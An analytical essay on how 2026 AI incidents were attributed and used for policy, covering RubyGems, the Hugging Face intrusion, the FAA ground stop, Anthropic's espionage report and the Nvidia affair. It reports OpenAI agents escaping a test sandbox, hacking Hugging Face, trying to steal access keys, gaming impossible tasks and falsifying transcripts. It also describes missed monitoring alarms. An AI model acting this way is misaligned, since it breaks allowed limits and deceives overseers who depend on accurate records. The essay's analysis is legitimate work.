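RubyGems is a public registry where programmers publish and download packages of Ruby code. On 11 May the security firm Mend.io noticed more than 120 suspicious new packages there. Within a day, according to the firm's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, thousands of new accounts had uploaded tens of thousands more, and RubyGems stopped accepting new members while it cleaned up. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend and belongs to the registry's security team, said publicly on 12 May that RubyGems was dealing with "a major malicious attack".

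Many of the packages collected pages from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark, and stored the results on RubyGems. The pages were mostly calendars and agendas for council meetings, which were already public.

On 13 May, Edwards (2026) offered four possible explanations in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, an early report for the security firm Socket. The packages might be spam, a trial run of a self-spreading program, an automated collector using the registry for storage, or a deliberate test of how someone could abuse it. The automated collector was close to the truth, but Edwards still thought a skilled person was behind the campaign. He saw "confident, experienced Ruby authorship" in the code, and he took the use of several access keys as a plan to keep going if RubyGems cancelled one.

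Socket's chief executive, Feross Aboukhadijeh, was more doubtful about the attacker's skill. He thought such a noisy operation usually pointed to testing, automation or spam, according to *Attackers Weaponize RubyGems for Data Dead Drops* (Culafi, 2026). By contrast, Mend admitted it did not know the operation's purpose but thought the steady interest in British government sites ruled out casual crime, writing that "Someone planned this." *Malicious Ruby Gems Fuel GemStuffer Data Theft Campaign*, an advisory from the security vendor Hive Pro, described the public council pages as "sensitive government data".

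Mend made the mistake that Jervis described. It saw many packages behaving in the same way and inferred that someone had planned it. But many copies of one AI model working on similar tasks will also behave alike, without a plan. Mend sells protection against attacks on code registries, so finding a determined attacker suited its business. Socket sells similar protection, though, and its chief executive played down the attacker.

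None of these analysts named a state, although a foreign intelligence service might well collect documents from British government websites. They probably held back because the documents were public and had no obvious value as secrets.

The correction came four months later, on 11 September, when the Nightingale Collective, an outside non-profit AI safety group, reported that OpenAI's agents had been responsible. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the group found that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names or listed it as their author. The agents had also targeted the same kinds of files, using the same methods, as agents that had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board for themselves.

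The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the resemblance to the wiki was the best evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). The names were weaker evidence, because anybody can type "oai" into a package, and somebody who wanted to embarrass OpenAI might have done so. Part of the delay arose because the first analysts had nothing to compare the packages with. The packages had been available since May, but the wiki case became public only in September.

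OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This describes the council pages fairly but leaves out the agents' worst act, which according to Willison was trying to steal users' access keys. It is not clear whether they succeeded.

The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible for the attack. Willison thought OpenAI had either been unable to find the attack in its own records or had found it and kept quiet. The first seems more likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their company's role only from the Nightingale Collective's findings. But both sources are anonymous, and ignorance is less embarrassing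 for OpenAI than concealment would be.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, realised much sooner that it was dealing with AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion "end to end". The company had used AI itself to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model the agents ran on. It had reported the intrusion to the police and accused nobody.

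But it still assumed that there was an attacker. It considered whether somebody had got round the safeguards of a commercial model or was running a freely available model without any. It wrote about the "adversary" and about separating real damage from decoys, and said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. The company had expected people to attack with AI agents, so when it found agents, it inferred that a person was using them to attack. That was a sensible guess on the evidence it had, but nobody had sent these agents to attack Hugging Face.

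The Korea Times later reported that Hugging Face had suspected an AI agent "acting on its own", which makes the company's first guess sound more accurate than it was. Hugging Face had found that agents ran the intrusion without a person directing each step, but it had not suggested that the agents chose the target themselves. A government judging a similar case would need to treat these as separate questions, since a state could choose a target and send agents that need no further direction.

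OpenAI had the evidence that settled the matter. In its technical report, OpenAI explained that it had been testing its models' hacking ability in a supposedly sealed environment, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped that environment on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the company. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced the incident under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address it.

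The correction therefore took five days from Hugging Face's first disclosure, and it depended partly on luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected by the breach. OpenAI got in touch again on 20 July because its own investigation had found some Hugging Face credentials that needed cancelling. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the breach.

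OpenAI had earlier chances to find out. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut the system down, and the tests resumed on 7 July. So when Hugging Face described its intruder on 16 July, some people at OpenAI already knew that the company's agents had broken their limits. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood in early July how much the agents were communicating with one another. The American government had much the same problem in the Gulf of Tonkin, where an important report was on file but apparently nobody deciding what to do had it in mind.

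Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site even earlier, on 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity in its August report, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further than that. They stressed that they had no evidence of a successful breach in May.

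OpenAI's behaviour in July is still fairly good evidence of honesty. It told the victim on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, although the admission was certain to damage the company. But Hugging Face already had the matching credentials and the police had a report, so OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out anyway.

### Can anyone check the company's account?

The claim that nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face concerns events inside OpenAI, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence for it. The company let three outside researchers examine some of this evidence. Two came from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on the premises and published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

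They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were trying to get a passing score anyway. Some joined the attack even though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. This is the best public evidence that the attack was a control incident.

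The researchers acknowledged some limits to their investigation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable.

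The most troubling finding for future cases is that the agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. That is too little to overturn the conclusion, but it means that even an honest company could give investigators partly false records.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to investigate thoroughly. A foreign government whose systems had been attacked would be unlikely to get such access to an American laboratory. Without it, the government would have to decide whether to believe the company's account, which would be hard to accept if it already distrusted the United States.

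Accounts of the agents' purpose still differ slightly. In a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. A security researcher at Georgetown University compared it to a student breaking into the teacher's house for the answer key. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Anyone deciding whom to blame can leave this question open, because none of the explanations requires that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

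Some critics think that OpenAI was too quick to blame its technology. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that the system had not gone rogue, because people had decided to switch off safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. Cools is right that those decisions make OpenAI responsible for what happened, but a company can be badly at fault for an accident without having intended an attack. The instructions were to attack a test target, and the transcripts suggest that agents recognised the difference between that and a real one.

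### Notes in Russian

On 16 November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run an automated attack system. The system looked for weaknesses in widely used software and exploited them without human involvement (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google's analysts believed it was the first attack to run this way from beginning to end. The data they recovered pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

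The description "Russian-speaking" is based on Russian comments in the code, which are explanatory notes that the computer ignores. One comment, in a settings file, was an instruction to the user to enter access keys there and not in a chat. Somebody who wrote, adapted or used the system could therefore probably read Russian. The comment is also evidence of a human user, which is more useful than the language for ruling out a control incident. The mention of a chat suggests that an AI model may have written the comment for somebody who was talking to it in Russian, though this is only a guess.

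The notes do not show which country the attackers were in, because many people outside Russia speak Russian, including millions in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. They also do not show that a government was involved, or that the person who wrote the code also ran it, since criminals copy and sell each other's tools. A false note is easy to plant, especially now that a language model can write fluent comments in almost any language. Google's researchers were right, on this evidence, not to name a group or a state.

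The RubyGems packages also contained notes, including a comment, reported by Willison, in which one of the agents called its own program a "malicious crawler". An investigator who took that literally would have read it as an admission of bad intent, yet OpenAI maintains that the underlying task was benign. The letters "oai" in the same packages turned out to be a true clue, but mainly because the comparison with the wiki supported them. Investigators can use notes in code to decide where to look, but they need some other kind of evidence before they blame anyone.

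A careful finding may quickly lose its qualifiers as people repeat it. "Russian-speaking hackers" easily becomes "Russian hackers", and then "Russia". After the missile fell on Przewodów, one anonymous official's claim turned into confirmation by several sources within hours, and the same could happen here without anybody intending to deceive.

### The American ground stop

The computer failures in the United States in November 2026 are a useful comparison because suspicion of a foreign attack was strong and no AI was involved. At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November, air traffic controllers began to lose some of their radar and radio connections. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for about four hours. Airlines and other operators cancelled roughly 12,000 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

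Between Thursday 12 and Tuesday 17 November, disruptions also hit Microsoft's email services, the network of the National Security Agency, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and United Airlines, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*. Americans had good reasons to be nervous. So many cyberattacks had occurred the month before that people called it "Black October". The United States had also gone to war with Iran, which had threatened to retaliate with cyberattacks.

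The head of the FBI, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a conference call because they were also worried about an attack by another country, according to Ma (2026) in *The White House situation room and national security apparatus went into action*. Ma's magazine, Fortune, had asked in a headline on the day of the ground stop whether the failures had a common explanation "following China's AI espionage scandal".

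Other people suspected AI. The FAA had been introducing new AI tools for managing air traffic, and speculation quickly centred on them, according to Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*. When a reporter asked about a link on Friday evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin answered, "We're looking at that."

By Saturday the government had a different explanation. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing old copper telephone lines with fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and equipment there had flooded the network with connection attempts. Similar equipment installed three weeks earlier in Amarillo, Texas, had made the problem worse. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was no evidence of anything nefarious or related to AI, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms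 network upgrade* (2026). The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, ruled out a foreign actor.

Officials gave two kinds of evidence for this. Mullin and Duffy both said there was no "chatter", meaning nobody was discussing or boasting about an attack online. That is weak evidence, because a competent intelligence service would not boast, and an AI agent acting against orders would have no reason to. The much stronger evidence was that the network recovered once engineers cut off the two sites. Jalopnik adds that the network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker would have needed somebody inside an FAA building.

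Duffy was still claiming slightly more than his evidence supported. On 15 November, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA and L3Harris did not yet know whether the equipment was faulty or someone had installed it wrongly. Until they had examined it, they could not completely exclude tampering. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more careful. He told a House committee on 18 November that "based on what we know today" the failures were separate, came from maintenance and technical changes, and were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there was "zero evidence" of malicious actors.

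The public has much less evidence about the other failures than about the ground stop, so it has to take Clayton's word for most of them. He is probably right, because large computer systems fail often, and people who already expect an attack will notice several failures in a week that they might otherwise have ignored.

### Fifty billion dollars

On the evening of the ground stop, before the FAA had publicly named the cause, Duffy asked Congress for $50 billion, saying, "This is an emergency."

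Duffy had been asking for more money well before the emergency. Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion in July 2025 to modernise air traffic control, and in January 2026 Duffy was asking for another $20 billion. On 12 November, the day before the ground stop, he and the White House budget director, Russ Vought, sent Congress a letter asking for $30.1 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Travel Hell Continues* (2026), which cites the newspaper Roll Call.

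That does not make the ground stop a pretext. Duffy had long said the equipment was too old, and he very likely believed it. The event partly supported him, since the old equipment became unstable under the flood of data. But it supported him less than he suggested. New equipment had started the flood, and Mullin said the problem was adding it piece by piece to the old network. Bedford also said the work in Arkansas was routine replacement, separate from the modernisation programme.

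The size of the request is harder to justify. It rose by $19.9 billion in a day, before there was any finding about the cause that could explain the increase. Duffy later said that the $12.5 billion did not include a new telecommunications network. That is a reasonable argument for more money, but he could have made it on Thursday.

His denial of a foreign attack is weak evidence of his honesty. Unlike Poland and the United States after Przewodów, he gave up nothing by it, because the true explanation, a failure of old equipment, was a much better argument for new equipment than an attack by Iran would have been. He was also quick to suspect L3Harris of "incompetence" or of installing a faulty router, and to stress that the company owned the network. People who look only for false accusations against foreign states will miss this more ordinary use of an incident, in which an official blames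 a contractor and asks for a bigger budget.

### Do AI incidents invite false blame?

| Incident | Date in 2026 | First suspect | Who held the decisive evidence | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | From 11 May | An unknown human attacker, spammer or tester | OpenAI, though the packages were public | Four months |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | An unknown attacker using AI agents | OpenAI | Five days from disclosure |
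| Attacks on French websites | Reported 16 November | Russian-speaking hackers | Google has the code, but nobody has named the operators | No correction so far |
| Ground stop | 13 November | A foreign state, or the FAA's AI tools | The FAA and L3Harris | About a day |

In both control incidents, the first investigators wrongly assumed that a person had intended the attack, so AI incidents do seem easy to mistake for deliberate human attacks. But the first reports by Socket, Mend and Hugging Face did not list any state as a suspect. Neither those reports nor Reuters' later account of both incidents mentions a government accusing or punishing another state over what the agents had done. Two incidents cannot show that no government has ever wrongly blamed another state for an AI incident, but they do not support the claim that this mistake is already common.

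The investigators' restraint may not mean much, because the circumstances made it easy. The victims were a code registry and a private company. The analysts worked for firms that had no foreign policy and nothing to gain from accusing China or Russia. Of the four conditions that favour a pretext, only lasting ambiguity was clearly present at RubyGems. If an agent broke into a defence ministry during a crisis, the investigators would work for a government that might gain from accusing a rival.

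The ground stop suggests that the target and timing of an incident affect who is blamed first more than whether AI is involved. Officials considered within hours whether a foreign state was responsible, though no AI was involved, because the failure hit a vital system at a tense moment. Some members of the public wrongly blamed AI for the failure, which a router had caused. Wrongly blaming AI may become more common as AI failures become more familiar, and it could help a government or company hide an ordinary blunder or a deliberate attack.

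The count of false accusations is also likely to be too low, because the known control incidents are only those that somebody eventually identified correctly. We know that RubyGems was a control incident only because outside researchers happened to recognise the agents' habits from another case. If a government had wrongly blamed a rival for an AI agent's intrusion and nobody had corrected it, the event would now be recorded as an attack by that rival.

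The time a correction took varied mostly with who held the evidence and whether they knew they had it. The FAA and L3Harris ran the network that had failed, so engineers could disconnect a site and see whether the trouble stopped. Hugging Face had to wait for OpenAI, which took days to recognise that the agents were its own. RubyGems waited four months for a company that, if Reuters' sources are right, did not know it was involved.

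The culprit's ignorance is the most important difference from the older cases. The officers who blew up the railway at Mukden knew who had done it, and so did whoever fired the guns at Mainila. When the culprit knows the truth, a false denial is a lie, and investigators can look for signs of lying. If RubyGems had asked OpenAI in June whether it was behind the attack, the company might well have said no and believed it. A government whose laboratories run many agents could also sincerely deny an intrusion that its agents had carried out, so a rival that believed the denial was honest would still not know who had attacked it.

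## How AI incidents have been used for policies already wanted

People can use an AI incident to argue for a policy even if they accuse nobody of causing it. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, some people asked for slower AI development, some for fewer chip exports to China, and some for freer use of open models, which anyone can download and run. Most of them had been asking for the same thing before the incidents.

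### What people already wanted

The Biden administration began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. On 4 December 2025 six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have frozen for at least 30 months sales of chips more powerful than those already allowed (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025)).

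Many people also wanted the United States to race China, but they disagreed about what that required. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was a Chinese victory and that the government therefore shouldn't regulate it. OpenAI used China as an argument against state AI laws in 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts used the race to argue for the SAFE Chips Act. David Sacks, who helped write the White House's AI policy, warned about losing the race while insisting that Nvidia should be free to sell China all but its latest chips. So when politicians mention the race after an incident, we don't know which policy they want.

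There are also dated records of people seeking the other policies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked the leading laboratories to pause for at least six months. Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency to license the developers of the most capable models. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised Meta for how it had released an open model, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged such models. As for security and infrastructure budgets, the transport secretary had asked for billions well before the ground stop.

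People already want so many different AI policies that almost any AI incident will help someone argue for theirs. If wanting a policy beforehand were enough to prove pretext, nearly everyone who has commented on an incident would be guilty of it, including people who have sincerely warned of a danger for years and now think they have seen it.

The correction test also needs adjusting. Campaigners usually have several reasons for a policy, so whether they drop the example is more revealing than whether they drop the policy. A sincere advocate should be able to say which fact about the incident supports his warning, and should stop citing the incident if that fact turns out to be false, while someone indifferent to the truth will keep citing it.

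### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that hackers had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It attributed the operation "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

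Anthropic had good evidence of what Claude had done, because the hackers' requests went through its own systems. It had noticed the hackers in mid-September and banned their accounts. But outsiders could not check its report. The company did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could look for, and it gave the public little reason to accept the attribution to China beyond its own confidence.

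When Senator Chris Murphy reacted by demanding urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. He thought their real aim was to regulate open models out of existence. Some security researchers had narrower doubts. Dan Tentler asked in Ars Technica why attackers got so much out of these models when everybody else found them unreliable.

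LeCun was right that Anthropic already favoured certain policies before the attack. On 8 September 2025, just before it noticed the hackers, it had endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for strict chip controls in January 2025. A dangerous attack by Chinese spies suited both positions. It also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company argued that defenders would need the same abilities in Claude that the hackers had used.

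The incident was a poor argument against open models, though, because the hackers had used a closed one. A supporter of restrictions could answer that Anthropic was at least able to ban the hackers because its model was closed. The report recommended that security teams try AI for defence and that developers improve their safeguards and share information about threats, but it did not propose any laws.

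A month earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and "fear-mongering", and Amodei had replied that the company had supported exempting developers with annual revenue below $500 million from SB 53. That reasonably answers the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but it doesn't show whether the later espionage report was accurate. Sacks's accusation also shows that critics believed Anthropic frightened people for profit before the report came out. LeCun, for his part, worked for a company known for releasing open models. The critics were therefore already inclined to dismiss such a report, just as Anthropic was inclined to publish one.

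Two details suggest that Anthropic cared whether its account was true. It disclosed that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results and invented login details, which made both the product and the attack less impressive. It also soon corrected a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The break-in at Hugging Face makes Tentler's doubt look weaker, but it doesn't help determine whether the Chinese state was behind the 2025 campaign. Anthropic probably believed what it published and was probably glad to publish it.

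After Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used American AI to spy, federal policy moved against what the company wanted on both chip exports and state AI laws. The following month, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump also signed an order meant to curb state AI laws.

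### Four uses of the Hugging Face intrusion

People who want to slow AI down had long warned that a capable system pursuing a goal might break the limits set for it, and the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents fitted that warning. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This suggests some real concern about the danger, since an indifferent company would be less likely to invite outsiders to look for it, but admitting evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

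For advocates of a slowdown, the essential fact is that nobody ordered the attack, and the outside researchers who read the agents' transcripts supported that. If an employee had in fact chosen Hugging Face as a target, an honest advocate would have to find another example. Even if nobody ordered the attack, the incident doesn't show that slower development would have prevented it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and restarted its tests after a warning, and a more careful company could have avoided both without slowing development.

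*How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many observers thought OpenAI was blaming its AI for its own staff's decisions. Advocates of a slowdown also have some reason to prefer an account that blames the AI, because a dangerous machine supports their case better than a badly run test does. They should therefore be especially careful with that account.

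Defenders of open models had a good argument, but they also exaggerated how much an open model had helped during the attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the details set off the models' safeguards. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Being able to do this is a real advantage of open models. But Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had been "able to contain it very quickly using this model". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the investigators' reports and found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology that quotes both men, concludes that Hugging Face mostly used the model afterwards, to find out what had happened. Hugging Face's business depends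 on hosting such models, so it had an interest in saying that one had helped contain the attack.

The exaggeration then spread. Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", and state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted a hashtag about Hugging Face seeking the model's help. One Chinese cybersecurity think tank concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. This doesn't follow, because the American models had refused to help rather than trying and failing.

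The evidence doesn't support treating all this as a plan made in Beijing. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese outlets know nationalism sells. *Science and Technology Daily*, which belongs to a government ministry, covered the investigation soberly and reported that no human had told the agents to attack. Xinhua's claim also had an American source, Jernite. Whether Xinhua was indifferent to the truth depends on whether it kept repeating the claim after Patel and others had questioned it. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the security company Qihoo 360, has software to sell, but he made the most sensible Chinese comment when he asked that reports of AI incidents separate confirmed facts from speculation.

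None of this helped Z.ai much in Washington. On 8 September the American cyber defence agency named it among six Chinese companies that had allegedly copied American models on a huge scale (AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026)). In July, dozens of American start-ups had written to the administration, urging it not to ban or strictly restrict foreign-made models. AFP doesn't connect their letter with Hugging Face, and the start-ups had a simpler motive, since many companies prefer Chinese models for their lower price.

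The White House wanted to speed up AI development, so it can't have used the intrusion as a pretext for slowing down. In late September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. But a leader can also ignore an incident because it is awkward, and it isn't clear from the public remarks whether Trump studied the evidence and judged the risk worth taking or didn't care what had happened.

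### What is known about the Nvidia affair

The Nvidia case concerned the chips that AI runs on, not wrongdoing by an AI system. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, and she was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her, and on the 12th he resigned after a report of a second affair. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors.

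| Claim | Evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang and did not tell the board | He admits both |
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China | He admits it, but denies that Nvidia knowingly took part |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips | Alleged. Megaspeed denies it and the Justice Department is investigating |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Alleged by American officials and suspected by Singaporean ones. Beijing denies it |
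| Jensen Huang gave her secrets | He denies it, and the board said it had no reason to think national security had suffered |

Jensen Huang made most of these admissions and denials at a Senate hearing on 3 December, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). He said Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed but had the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and that the government had never briefed him about her.

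The spying claim is weaker than much of the coverage implies. Reporters have variously described her as an intelligence asset, a suspected asset, and someone who had contact with a Chinese spy agency. At a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing on 13 November, a Bloomberg reporter cited a CNN story in which several sources said the intelligence did not prove she was a spy and called the description "over-torqued" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026* (2026)). Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at MI6, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that "No one has offered solid evidence either way".

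According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel has since told House committees that the woman asked Jensen Huang for a job handling government relations in China. A spy might well want such a job, but so might an ambitious businesswoman who knew Huang, so the request is weak evidence either way.

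### Bills older than the scandal

Republicans and Democrats reacted by pressing for three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would push allies to restrict chipmaking machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the package.

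The policy predated the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three bills earlier in the year, and in March Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had asked the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China (The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*). Eastland's sources said the texts had barely changed by the time they were added to the defence package. In 2025 Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure from that year's defence bill. After the scandal, fewer people were willing to defend the company.

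One commentator sees this as the whole explanation. alimcforever (2026), in *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National Security”*, notes that a fourth bill, on renting chips remotely, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January and then sat in a Senate committee until November. On this account, Jensen Huang's resignation removed the obstacle. That is partly right, since a former congressional aide described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of two of the three bills. But the Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, in part by campaigning against the AI industry. The sponsors would also have been in a hurry without a spy, because unfinished bills die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* explains.

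Politicians can take advantage of a scandal without using it as a pretext. On 9 November Warren and Banks called Alice Huang a "suspected spy" and said the relationship made their existing concerns "even more urgent". They kept the word "suspected" and presented the affair as an extra reason for concern. At the December hearing Warren told her colleagues that the main questions were not about "who Mr. Huang slept with". If Alice Huang turned out to have no link with Chinese intelligence, most of Warren's argument would still hold, because it is based on smuggling that Jensen Huang now admits.

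Others were less careful. In the opening statement reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott said that "our national security was jeopardized", but a few minutes later he made the claim conditional with an "if". Alex Bores, a New York politician who co-founded a group that campaigns for export restrictions, hoped the affair would be "the final nail in the coffin" for the policy of selling chips to China, though the affair can't show whether that policy is wise.

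Webster (2026), in *Welcome to the Trump-Nvidia-China-AI Hyper-Spectacle*, points out that a spy story makes it harder to ask whether billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips are a dire threat to the United States or a series of very large violations of the export rules. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, thinks the export controls are a mistake because they push Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers. He is right that the scandal lets supporters of the controls skip this argument. But he goes too far when he writes that the coverage seemed "designed to preempt" it, since newspapers would print a story about a billionaire and an alleged spy without any such aim.

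The administration also tightened its own rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against letting Chinese companies use restricted chips through foreign data centres, and required licences for exports to several countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) shows that the rule is detailed, so officials probably started drafting it before the story broke. They did not add Megaspeed to the trade blacklist until 23 November, although Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company in June 2025.

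### Beijing's charge, and Beijing's own case

On 12 November Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the United States should stop "fabricating the 'Chinese spy' narratives as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026)). Members of Congress already wanted the restrictions, so the accusation of pretext is at least arguable, but she offered no evidence that the narratives were fabricated.

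The fabrication theory also assumes Washington was more united than it was, an error Jervis would have recognised. Members of Congress wanted the bills, but the suspicion came from intelligence officials serving a president who had relaxed chip controls and then helped Jensen Huang get his job back. The Commerce Department had also been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The administration had little apparent reason to invent a spy to justify restrictions it had spent a year loosening. Whoever spoke to The New York Times may have leaked the suspicion because they wanted tighter controls, but that would not mean they made it up.

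Beijing had a prior policy too, since it has long objected to American chip controls. Its denials are almost no evidence either way, because it routinely rejects such accusations and would deny this one whether or not it was true. On 9 and 10 November a spokesman called the spying claim unfounded in nearly the same words, and did not answer when a reporter asked whether Alice Huang was a Chinese citizen and where she was (La Nouvelle Tribune (2026)). Bloomberg reported that she was in Beijing, and Mao said she knew nothing about it (Exame (2026)). China had dismissed British warnings about spies in Parliament a year earlier (Zhao (2025), in *China urges UK to cease boring, unfounded spying accusations*). In April 2026 it called American charges of AI theft "utterly groundless" (CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026)).

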